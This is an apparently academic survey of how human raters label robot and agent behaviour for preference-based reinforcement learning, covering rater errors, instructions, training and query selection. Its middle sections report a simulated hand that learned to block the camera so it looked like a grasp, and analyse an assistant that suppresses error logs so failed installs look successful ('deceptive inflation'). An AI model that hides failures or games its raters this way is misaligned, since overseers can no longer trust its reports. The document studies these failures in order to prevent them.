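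Even running speed can be hard to judge from video. In the first round of one trial, a volunteer compared six policies for a simulated humanoid that was supposed to run as fast as possible. The volunteer didn't know the policies' true scores, but correctly ruled out the two worst (0.192 and 0.593), whose robots mostly spun around, and then the next two (2.517 and 2.744), which were slower than the last two (4.520 and 5.937). The volunteer judged speed by how quickly a robot left the picture, but the last two robots ran in slightly different directions, and the volunteer chose the slower one.

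This mistake is easy to make because a robot running at 30 degrees to the plane of the picture appears to move at only 87 percent of its real speed. The error did little lasting harm in this trial. The volunteer's choices in the next four rounds scored 6.069, 6.814, 6.363 and 6.983, although in the trial's fourth round the volunteer again missed the best policy, which scored 6.813.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

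OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of the backflip research, describes a more serious failure. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) adds that the hand was simulated and the object was a ball.

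In video from a single camera, a hand around a ball can look nearly the same as a hand in front of it, because a flat picture contains little information about depth. If raters mistake one for the other, both get about the same learned reward, and the robot learns whichever is easier to reach through reinforcement learning.

Collecting more labels would not have helped. Accidental key presses cause random errors that largely average out, but the illusion misleads raters in the same direction each time, so extra labels only add support for the wrong reward. Training also makes the problem worse. The volunteer who misjudged running speed was comparing existing policies, whereas the grasping policy was being trained to score well on the raters' mistaken judgments, so the misleading behaviour became more common.

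OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. The announcement shows that raters can reward an illusion, but not how often they do, because it doesn't give the number of misleading clips before or after the change.

### A theory of raters who see part of the state

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training produces when raters see only part of what is going on. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, such as a video, and considers every course of events s that could have produced it. The rater's estimate of the total reward is

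estimate(o) = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

where G(s) is the true total reward for s, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to s after seeing o. The difference between two estimates then goes through the usual logistic curve. A program that assumes raters see everything will fit these estimates and treat them as true totals. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore the one that looks best to the rater.

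One worked example uses a software assistant instead of a robot. The assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs them. The rater reads only a log of the results. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, so the log doesn't show when an installation has failed.

| What happened | What the log shows | True total reward |
|---|---|---|
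| Stopped after installing the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 |
| Installed CUDA as well | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | Drivers installed, then an error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −4 − r |

Here r is an extra penalty because the rater dislikes hidden failures. The first and last rows produce the same log. If q is the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure on seeing that log, the estimate is

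q × (−4 − r) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q(5 + r)

A visible error always gets −4, so hiding the error scores higher whenever q is less than 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, showing the error scores higher only if the rater is more than 83 percent sure of a hidden failure.

Suppose r is 1, q is 0.5 and CUDA installs successfully half the time. Leaving errors visible is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. Hiding them is actually worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, but a hidden failure looks like −2 to the rater, so the policy appears to be worth 4.5. Training therefore picks the policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better than the truly best one and the rater overestimates its value by more than that of the best one. The term does not require an intention to deceive.

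A rater can also be too suspicious. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10 percent of the time. The best policy is then to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But a rater with q = 0.9 who sees the short log estimates its value at −4.4, so attempting the installation with errors visible, which is worth −2.5, looks better. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

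They prove that if training selects a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the program has unlimited comparisons, and that the rater's choices follow the formula. The grasping hand fits the description of deceptive inflation, because two different states gave nearly the same picture and the raters were not suspicious enough.

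A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves, and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, would not be misled on average. No real rater is in that position, but the researchers also studied a weaker remedy, in which the program is given the rater's beliefs and takes them into account. Even then, the labels may not fully determine the reward. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the labels fix only the average value of those two cases, weighted by the rater's beliefs. A fitted reward could assign an enormous value to success with suppressed errors and still predict every answer correctly.

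Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulated settings, giving the program the simulated rater's exact choice probabilities. The standard fit led to a suboptimal policy in all four. The corrected fit found the best policy in three, but they attributed one of these successes to luck because the labels there were not enough to determine the answer. They also prove that when the labels are sufficient, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred totals.

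Because nobody can write down a rater's beliefs about every joint position in a video, Lang and Forré describe beliefs through a few broad features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. If the hand is only in front of the ball but the rater thinks it is holding the ball and approves, a program that is given this belief can attribute the approval to grasping, which is what the rater wanted. This requires a reliable model of what people believe when they watch a video. Lang and Forré propose building one from large pretrained AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

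### Better views and added data

It is often easier to improve the video than to model the rater's mistakes. A second camera at the side would have shown whether the hand was around the ball or only in front of it. A camera can also move as the task proceeds. In *VISTA*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) built a program that chooses a viewpoint for each step of a simulated task. Given a list of actions, it works out which part of an object matters for each one and keeps that part in view without losing the surroundings. In a study with 21 people, it ranked first in 96 percent of tasks against a fixed camera and a method that looks for angles showing many surfaces of the object evenly.

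Those viewers were following a task rather than choosing between two attempts at it. A system for comparisons would also need to keep the two camera views matched, or raters could mistake a difference in viewpoint for a difference in behaviour.

FARPLS, the labelling system of Lyu and colleagues, keeps the two videos and adds information around them. Buttons mark important moments, such as collisions, the pick-up and the highest point of the can's path, and replay them in a loop. Each moment comes with a still from the angle that shows it best, for example from above for the distance to the table's edge. The system also computes 11 features of each run, including contact force and power use, which is estimated from how much the joints rotate. It charts the feature whose value lies the most standard deviations from the average.

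The researchers tested FARPLS with 42 people, half of whom used an ordinary two-video display instead. Each person compared 105 different pairs of runs by the simulated arm, plus 10 repeated pairs to check whether they gave the same answer twice.

| | Two videos only | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
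| Confidence in own labels (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

Only the differences in consistency and time were statistically significant. To gauge the gain in consistency, suppose a rater has a settled preference and mistakenly answers against it with the same probability e each time. Two answers then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 79 percent implies an error rate of about 12 percent, and 89 percent implies about 6 percent. Measured in bits, an answer at the lower error rate carries about 1.4 times as much information. It also took 1.4 times as long, so by this rough estimate FARPLS produced about the same amount of information per minute of rater time.

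Interviews afterwards showed that, of the 21 people with the ordinary display, 18 had overlooked power use, 14 contact force and 8 the gripper's orientation. None had overlooked collisions. Yet when asked whether they might have missed important details, both groups gave answers near the middle of the scale. Researchers therefore cannot count on raters to press "can't tell" when a video leaves out something they would care about.

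The study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the displays. FARPLS also praised people for consistent answers, suggested a break after inconsistent ones, and showed the most varied pairs first, while the other group got random pairs. Some of the repeated pairs in FARPLS may therefore have been easier. Consistent answers can also be wrong, since a rater may misread a video the same way twice. The researchers had too few labels to fit a reward function and check whether a robot would learn more from labels collected with FARPLS.

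Extra displays are most useful when they show something the rater cares about but cannot see. For Anymal, an arrow showing the current command might have been enough. The display in Yu and colleagues' trials with simulated hands comes closer to showing the rater too much. Each hand has to turn an object to match a target displayed nearby, and a new target appears whenever it succeeds. Volunteers found it hard to judge how far the object was from the target, but they could count how often the target changed. Since every change marks a success, counting them is effectively reading the score.

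That is fine for training the hand, but it defeats the purpose of an experiment on whether people can judge behaviour from video. Christiano and colleagues guarded against a similar shortcut by the program. Their learned reward for Atari games took screen images as input and could have relied on the displayed score, so they covered the score in all seven games, along with the enemy count in one and the speedometer in another.

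The charts in FARPLS influence raters more subtly. The system highlights features because they are unusual, which may lead raters to treat them as important. One participant reasonably relied on power use to choose between two runs when collisions and smoothness didn't separate them. A rater who always picked the run with the lower number would be very consistent, but an engineer could have written that rule into the reward function without asking anyone. When a program can already compute the features, raters mainly show how much each one should count, for example how much extra contact force is acceptable for a faster run.

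## What participants are told and how they are trained

In some studies, researchers give raters written instructions on what makes one clip better than another, and in others they leave this to the rater. The questions to settle include whether a robot that slides quickly on its back is better than one that stands still, and whether raters should consider what will probably happen after the clip ends.

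### The 2017 instructions

Christiano and colleagues asked their contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and to judge only events they saw in it. The second instruction matches the standard formula, which counts only the rewards within a clip. In the example of the car speeding towards a wall, a contractor who followed this instruction would have to prefer the car that has not crashed yet.

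Participants were also given a specific rule for most of the simulated robots, often a first priority followed by a tie-breaker. For Hopper, the first priority was for the robot's centre to move to the right, and moving left was worse than not moving at all. If two clips were roughly equal on this, participants were to choose the one in which the centre was higher. A Hopper that stays up can hop again, so the tie-breaker lets participants take a little account of what might happen next, which the general rule forbids.

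For Ant, a four-legged robot, contractors were told to judge first whether the robot was upright, and to use speed to the right as a tie-breaker. These instructions could conflict when neither robot was upright, because contractors were told both that the robot's centre should be as high as possible and that the faster robot should win. If one robot was higher and the other faster, a contractor could justify choosing either.

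In the Reacher task, an arm has to keep a green dot near a red one. According to the instructions, a clip in which the dots were near for a while and far for a while was worse than one in which they stayed at an intermediate distance. Suppose the dots are 1 unit apart for half of one clip and 9 units apart for the other half, and 5 units apart throughout a second clip. The average distance is 5 in both, so a penalty proportional to distance would be the same for each. The average squared distance is 41 in the first clip and 25 in the second, so the instruction amounts to penalising something like the square. Christiano and colleagues describe the benchmark rewards as linear in distance, so a rater who followed the instruction would sometimes disagree with the true reward. In the end, one of the researchers labelled Reacher and Half-Cheetah because time was short.

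Contractors could press "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. The program learns from ties but discards "can't tell" answers, so someone who presses "tie" out of confusion adds false information. For Atari games, contractors were also told to press "can't tell" only if they were truly confused.

Atari contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, because a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about. When judging clips, they had to ignore how many lives a player had left. They had to treat the player's performance as average if it was already dead when the clip began, but as definitely bad if the clip might contain even one frame of the death. The robot instructions didn't include any similar practice, so those contractors had less chance to learn what the robot could have done better.

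### When the wording changes what the robot learns

On most of the simulated robots, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. On Ant, however, the policy trained on human labels did significantly better. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction that labellers prioritise standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

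The order of priorities may explain the difference. If a benchmark gives 1 point per step for being upright and adds the robot's speed, a simulated rater will prefer a fallen ant sliding at a speed of 1.5 to one that stands still. A contractor who follows the instruction always picks the standing ant. To predict those answers, the program has to give standing a reward that outweighs any difference in speed, so the robot learns early to stay on its feet, which it needs to do before it can walk.

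This evidence is only suggestive, because the human result comes from one run rather than an average of five, as for the simulated rater, and nobody repeated the experiment without the sentence about standing. If the explanation is right, much of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the instruction. An engineer with the same insight might have got the same improvement without raters by raising the upright bonus in the true reward.

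Instructions can also leave out something that matters. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) reused the 2017 instructions for a simulated two-legged walker and wrote similar ones for standing and running. The policy they trained on the walking labels learned to run, with both feet off the ground at once. Under the 2017 instructions, raters look for movement to the right and then for height, but not for a foot on the ground, so raters who followed them had no reason to object to running.

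Fifty people, all given the same instructions, judged each pair of clips by choosing the first, the second, a tie or "cannot tell". In the first round, when the robot's movements were mostly random, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1, where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement). The researchers used the majority answer as the label and dropped pairs for which that answer was "cannot tell", at most 27 of the 200 in any round.

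### Rubrics and scores on the screen

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote three-step rubrics for *CLARIFY*, a method for choosing clearer queries. For a simulated arm turning a dial, the labeller first picks the clip in which the arm reaches the dial more accurately. If the clips are equal on that, the labeller picks the one with the better-closed gripper, and if they are still equal, the one in which the arm is closer to the target position. Each step names a component of the reward, such as "the reach component". The last step for a hammering task mentions "the quaternion component" (a quaternion is a set of four numbers that encodes an orientation). This wording would confuse most contractors, but the researchers did the labelling themselves and skipped queries that they found unclear.

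A rubric built from the reward's components makes agreement with the true reward more likely, but it doesn't guarantee it, because a strict order of priorities is different from a formula. For the simulated walker, the rubric puts stable standing first, then speed or smoothness, then upright posture. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write out the benchmark's reward for the same task:

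reward = standing score × (5 × speed score + 1) / 6

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the standing score combines height and upright posture. A robot that stands perfectly but doesn't move earns 1/6, or about 0.17, per step. A robot that moves at full speed with a standing score of 0.8 earns 0.8. A labeller who notices the difference in stability and follows the rubric must choose the first robot, although the second earns almost five times as much.

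Cao and colleagues also ran a small study in which five volunteers labelled clips of a simulated arm opening a window. Each volunteer got a description of the task and a short practice round. The screen showed two clips side by side, with each clip's cumulative reward above it for reference when the choice was close. This was apparently the true reward, since the researchers explain that a clip can score well under it and still look clumsy to a person.

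They also asked the volunteers to avoid ties, so that every query would produce a decision. On its own, this mostly adds noise, because forced choices between equal clips are random and largely cancel out over many queries. But with the true reward on the screen, an unsure volunteer could choose the clip with the higher total, which is the answer a simulated rater would give. Cao and colleagues reply that people didn't just follow the number. In pairs like the one they illustrate, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. They don't report how often this happened over the 400 queries, so it is unclear how many labels were based on the videos and how many on the score.

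### A given standard or the rater's own

All of these instructions give raters a standard to apply, but in Stanford ILIAD's *Drink Delivery Experiment*, raters use their own preferences. In its videos, a robot called Fetch works as a restaurant chef and has to bring a customer a drink. The instructions list five factors: which drink to serve, which way the pan's handle points, whether to carry the drink behind the stove or over it, how high above the pan to carry it, and how fast to move. They mention considerations on both sides, for instance that customers often like fast service but slow robots may feel safer, and let participants decide what matters.

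Each person answers 36 questions. In 10 of them they choose one video or say they are indifferent, and in 3 they say how well a single video fits their preferences. In the other 23 they move a slider to show how much better one video is than the other. Stanford ILIAD warns participants not to use the slider to express certainty. If the only difference between two videos is that one robot is slightly faster, a person may be completely sure which they prefer, but should move the slider only a little.

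Ordinary choices can't distinguish a strong preference from a slight but consistent one. If someone picks the slightly faster robot every time, the standard formula treats the difference as large. A slider lets participants report the size of the difference directly, but it brings back some of the difficulty of giving consistent scores.

Disagreement also means something different depending on whether raters apply a given standard or their own. If two contractors disagree about which Hopper moved further right, at least one of them has made a mistake, and a majority vote helps. But two people who disagree about how fast a drink should arrive may both be right about what they want. Suppose half the participants always prefer the fast robot and half always prefer the slow one. A program that pools their answers gets an even split and learns that speed doesn't matter, even though it matters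 to every participant. To capture their preferences, it would have to fit a separate reward function for each person, or at least for each group.

When researchers give participants a standard to apply, they can check the labels more easily by comparing them with the true reward. This comparison measures how well people apply a rule to video, but it provides little evidence about whether the method can capture a preference that nobody has written down.

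### Getting raters to follow the formula

Instructions can also tell people how to combine what they see. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) addressed the mismatch between people's choices and the standard formula. They tried to get people to answer the way a chosen formula assumes, rather than looking for a formula that describes people better.

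One study used the delivery-van game of Knox and colleagues, in which participants first learn what every move, coin and collision is worth. It randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group steered towards judging clips by partial return (the money made within the clip) or regret (how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones). To steer people, the researchers tried displaying the relevant number, training people to use it, and changing only the wording of the question.

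In the table, "match" is the share of labels that agree with the formula when it is applied without mistakes. The significance tests check whether the formula, given the true reward, assigned higher probabilities to the steered group's answers than to the control group's. To judge the learned rewards, the researchers split the labels into random subsets, fitted a reward function to each, and counted how often the resulting policy scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. They compared these counts on graphs, without a significance test.

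| Change | Target formula | People, steered / control | Match, control | Match, steered | Significant shift | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 49% | 75% | Yes | Better |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% | 76% | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 54% | 76% | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% | 75% | Yes | Better |
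| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60% | 86% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 73% | 73% | No | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 55% | 65% | Yes | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% | 69% | No | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Expected gain | 10 / 10 | 68% | 69% | No | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 66% | 61% | No | Mixed |

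The significant shifts have p-values below 0.01, except the shift from the new question about partial return, where p is below 0.05. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test for the numbers on screen, where the groups saw different clips, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the rest, where the groups saw the same clips. Both tests treat each label as independent. But in the experiments after the first, each group's 430 to 500 labels came from only nine or ten people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

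### Displaying the number and teaching the rule

In the first experiment, people compared clips while seeing each clip's partial return, labelled "score", or its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues never told them to use the number, but about three-quarters of their answers matched the formula based on it. This shows that people will readily follow a number on the screen. The method isn't practical, because displaying the number requires the true reward, and raters aren't needed if the true reward is already known.

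The size of the effect is also uncertain because the groups saw different mixtures of clips. Pairs in which one clip ended early made up about 46 percent of the partial-return group's data and 41 percent of the regret group's, but only 21 percent of the control group's. These pairs supply the constant that partial return can't otherwise determine, so they probably explain some of the improvement in the rewards learned from the partial-return group's data.

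The training experiment avoided this problem by giving every group the same 500 pairs, 50 to each person. For partial return, the training went as follows:

1. Participants learned how to work out a path's "score so far", calculated it for three clips, and got feedback on their answers.
2. They compared six pairs however they liked.
3. They learned the rule of always choosing the higher score so far, saw a worked example, and compared six more pairs with feedback.
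4. They learned what to avoid, such as choosing a van because it might do better later, and practised on another six pairs with feedback.

The regret group had similar lessons about the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. Both clips in a pair began in the same place, so the clip with the higher total also had the lower regret. In the real comparisons, each trained group saw a question that repeated its rule, such as which path had the highest score so far, while the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The result therefore reflects both the training and the wording of the question.

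Training brought both groups' labels closer to the formula they were taught, but the learned rewards improved only for regret. Policies learned from the partial-return group's labels were worse than those learned from the control group's. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included an early ending, which again left the constant poorly determined. When the researchers added 50 simulated labels for pairs in which one van reached its destination early, partial return produced near-optimal policies more often for every group. Training raters can't make up for clips that lack the necessary information. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better reward functions, which overlooks the worse policies from the partial-return group.

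They then tested whether training carries over to a new task. After the same lessons with the van, participants learned a second game with different rewards, in which a spaceship has to reach Earth past asteroid fields and space junk. People trained on partial return applied it even more reliably in this game, in 86 percent of answers. People trained on regret gave answers that matched regret no more often than the control group's did.

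The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning another game was too tiring. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 and the partial-return group rated it at 1.2. The regret group also rated their own skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Both differences are statistically significant, but 2.4 is close to the easy end, so difficulty with the calculation seems a better explanation than exhaustion. Training also had less room to help, since 73 percent of the control group's answers already matched regret. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition next time.

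The regret group's learned rewards in the space game still improved, although its labels were no closer to the formula. With ten people per group and no test of the difference, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

Rewording the question takes by far the least effort of the changes. The control group again saw "Which path do you prefer?" One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret. The researchers wrote the candidate questions themselves and chose among them by ranked vote. They planned for ten people per group but stopped at nine because they couldn't find a tenth person for the decision-making group who passed the comprehension test before the participant pool might have changed.

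Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return from 55 to 65 percent, about half the gain from full training. Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect (p = 0.685). The average loss under regret fell very slightly, an improvement, but the share of matching answers also fell, from 69.9 to 68.7 percent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list both measures as weak trends in the intended direction, but the fall in matching answers is in the opposite direction. Most likely, people asked for a plain preference already judge decisions to some extent, so the new question changed little.

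Even when people were asked about immediate outcomes, their answers still depended on how promising the van's final position was. An instruction like the 2017 one, to judge only events in the clip, probably brings raters' answers closer to the standard formula, but these results suggest that it does so only partly.

Both new questions led to near-optimal policies more often than the control question did. This fits the change in the labels for partial return, but the improvement for regret has no obvious cause, and the comparison again includes only nine people per group.

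A follow-up added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Chance can make a good decision end badly, so regret is no longer the same as the expected gain, which is the money made in the clip plus the change in what the van can expect to earn afterwards. One group saw the question about decision-making, which again targeted regret. The other saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to draw attention to where the van ends up. Neither question moved answers significantly towards its target, but the second moved them significantly towards regret. The researchers take this as evidence that wording can matter, though they couldn't predict how.

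### Recruitment, consent and exclusions

The raters in these studies range from the researchers themselves to crowdworkers. Metcalf and colleagues recruited 2,033 people in 46 countries through an internal crowdsourcing platform. Participants had to be able to read English. They chose whether to take part, could stop at any time without penalty, and earned a fixed amount per pair based on how long a pair was expected to take. The platform kept them anonymous, so the researchers knew nothing about their backgrounds. Participants judged 138 pairs on average, and one judged 1,897.

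Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited participants in the United States and aimed to pay them $15 an hour. For the first experiment, they used Amazon Mechanical Turk, required an approval rating of at least 99 percent and at least 100 completed studies, and paid $5. For the training and question experiments, they recruited fluent English speakers on Prolific, a similar marketplace for research studies. They paid $7.50 for the training experiment and $3.75 for the question experiment, because training made the session last about half an hour per person instead of a quarter of an hour.

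The university's ethics board had approved the research, but because of a mistake the Mechanical Turk participants never saw the approved consent form. The researchers reported this to the board, which allowed them to use the data.

After the comparisons, participants took a short test on the rules of the game, including a question on whether running into a roadblock is ever a good choice (it sometimes is). After looking at the distribution of scores, the researchers set the pass mark at 4.5 out of 7 in the first experiment and 3.5 out of 6 in the training and question experiments. As in the original van study, they also removed anyone who had ever preferred hitting a sheep.

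These rules removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment. The number for the first experiment is unknown because the researchers lost the excluded data. A project that keeps all its raters will probably get noisier labels than these experiments did.

The researchers could use the sheep rule only because they had set the standard. In a study of personal preferences, an unusual answer may be sincere, so removing everyone who gives one would also remove real differences in taste. The Stanford ILIAD study instead uses a two-question quiz to check whether people understand the task, for example what it means to move the slider far to the right.

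### Does training distort preferences?

One objection is that trained raters report the researchers' view instead of their own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that they change only how people turn their reward function into choices, not the reward function itself. A program that models choices using partial return will infer the wrong reward function from someone who looks ahead, so teaching that person to choose by partial return helps the program recover what they value. They also argue that no way of asking is neutral, citing Treiman and colleagues' finding that people change their answers when they believe the answers will train an AI system.

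The reply is sound in principle. A rater trained on partial return would choose the car that is about to hit the wall, but would reject any clip that shows the crash. The program can learn that crashing is bad from enough clips of both kinds.

A related worry is that the training simply taught people the point values better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that everyone they kept had passed the comprehension test, and that better knowledge of the game should make answers fit both formulas better. This is convincing for the group trained on partial return, whose answers fitted regret worse than the control group's did. It is less convincing for the group trained on regret, whose answers fitted partial return at least as well as the control group's. Only 1 of the 11 people in the regret group failed the checks, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other groups, so the regret training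 may well have improved people's understanding of the game as well as teaching them the rule.

People trained on partial return were asked how often they agreed that the better path is the one with the higher score so far. Their average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average for the regret rule was 6.3. The partial return group therefore often gave answers they didn't fully believe in, which is harmless only if the program treats those answers solely as judgements of partial return.

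None of the experiments could test the objection directly, because the researchers assigned everyone the same reward function, and participants had no preferences of their own about sheep and coins for the training to distort. Someone choosing how a robot should bring them a drink has no assigned points to add up. To follow the rule about the score so far, they would first have to invent a score, which might not match what they want.

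## Choosing which clips to compare, and when

A rater can answer about a thousand short queries an hour, while a training run contains enough clips for millions of pairs. The program would learn almost nothing from many of those pairs, because it can already predict the answer or because the clips look the same to a person. Researchers have proposed several rules for picking better pairs, but random choice has been surprisingly hard to beat.

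### Asking where the networks disagree

Christiano and colleagues picked the pairs of clips on which their three reward networks disagreed most. They measured disagreement as the variance of the networks' predictions of the probability that the rater would prefer the first clip.

Suppose the networks predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 both times, but the variance is 0.107 for the first pair and zero for the second. The networks' predictions for the first pair differ despite training on much the same labels, so the rater's answer will be evidence against at least one of them. All the networks predict that the clips in the second pair are about equally good. If they are right, the rater's choice will be close to random.

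Christiano and colleagues called this rule a crude approximation. In tests with a simulated rater, it did worse than random choice on some tasks. They would have preferred to choose the query with the highest expected value of information, but left that for later work.

### Expected information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) presents a rule of this kind for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. The program keeps many candidate sets of weights and raises the probability of those that predicted the rater's answers.

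An older rule, which Sadigh and colleagues had used for simulated driving, aims to eliminate as many candidates as possible with each answer. For two clips, it gives a query the score

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the probability of the first answer, averaged over the candidates. The score is highest when p is 0.5. Both pairs in the example above therefore get the top score, and so does a pair of identical clips, which can't teach the program anything. Bıyık and colleagues proved that identical clips are always a best solution under this rule. It had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at some other, more useful pair.

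Their replacement subtracts the rater's expected uncertainty from the program's:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. If we treat the three networks' predictions as equally probable candidates, the first pair scores 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits and the second scores 1 − 1 = 0.

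Ranking by disagreement would put those two pairs in the same order, but the two rules can rank other pairs differently. Predictions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 have the same variance as predictions of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The information gain is about 0.02 bits for the first set and 0.04 for the second, because the rater would answer the second query more confidently whichever candidate is right. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. The older rule splits the range in half, so the person has to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which nobody can tell apart.

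In a user study of both rules, 15 people watched simulated driving and a simulated tossing robot, and 12 watched a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 queries from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. People found the information-gain queries easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those queries. The study did not test random queries, though, and in a separate test with simulated raters, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing queries at random.

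The same calculation can determine when the program should stop asking queries. If each query carries a penalty in bits, for example to reflect the rater's time, the program should stop once no query is expected to provide more information than its penalty. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that this rule is optimal, because a query never becomes more informative, on average, after other queries have been answered. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines the method with demonstrations, which provide a first estimate for the queries to refine.

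### Choosing a whole batch

Picking one query at a time keeps raters waiting while the program updates its estimate. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose a batch at once, so that several people can label it in parallel. They describe each pair by a vector x, the difference between the two trajectories' features, and add up what the queries cover in a matrix:

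V = λI + sum over queries of x xᵀ

The determinant of V grows as the queries cover more directions, and D-optimal design, a method from experimental design, picks the pairs that increase it most. For example, with two features, speed and height, and λ = 1, the determinant is 2 × 1 = 2 after one query about a pair that differs by 1 in speed only. Another such query would raise it to 3 × 1 = 3, but a query about a pair that differs by 1 in height only would raise it to 2 × 2 = 4, so the program asks about height.

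The program can plan the batch in advance because none of this depends on the answers. It stops adding queries when the determinant is as large as it would be if a rater had labelled every collected pair once. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, with simulated preferences, the method did about as well as training on the true reward and needed far fewer queries than labelling every pair. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simple task. Their rule favours large differences in features, so it could select pairs of clips that are easy to tell apart but hard to rank, such as a fast, low hop and a slow, high one.

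### Pairs that people cannot tell apart

Choosing the pairs on which the networks' predictions disagree most tends to favour near-ties. If three networks estimate the difference between two clips' totals as 1, 0 and −1, the logistic curve turns these into predictions of 0.73, 0.5 and 0.27. If they estimate the difference as 5, 4 and 3, they disagree just as much about the rewards, but the predictions are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, and their variance is over a hundred times smaller. The pairs that look most informative are therefore often the ones a person finds hardest to judge. A simulated rater that always names the higher total can judge near-ties without difficulty, so experiments with one can hide the problem.

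Mu and colleagues measured this with a simulated rater that skips a query when the two clips' true total rewards are close. On four simulated tasks, the rater could answer only 13 to 32 percent of the queries chosen by disagreement, compared with 36 to 50 percent of those from a standard reward-learning method without this selection rule. Yet the disagreement method usually produced better policies. On a task where an arm sweeps an object into a target area, it succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the standard method. Fewer usable answers can evidently produce a better policy, at least when the rater skips hard queries instead of guessing.

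Their own method, CLARIFY, tries to keep the benefits of disagreement while avoiding near-ties. It works on a fixed set of recordings:

1. Raters label a random first batch and skip pairs they cannot judge.
2. A network learns to turn each clip into a list of 16 numbers, which places it at a point in an abstract space. Training moves the clips in answered pairs apart and the clips in skipped pairs together. It also groups preferred clips with one another and rejected clips with one another.
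3. The program compares the distances within answered pairs with those within skipped pairs. It then samples new pairs mostly at distances where answers were more common than skips.
4. From the pairs that remain, it asks about those with the most disagreement. The new labels update both networks, and the process repeats from step 2.

Mu and colleagues then tested CLARIFY on a simulated two-legged walker, rating the clips themselves. They ran each method three times, with 100 labels per run. In the table, "correct" means the answer agreed with the true reward.

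| | CLARIFY | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Queries the raters could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that were correct | 87% | 67% |
| Policy's true reward | 421 | 266 |

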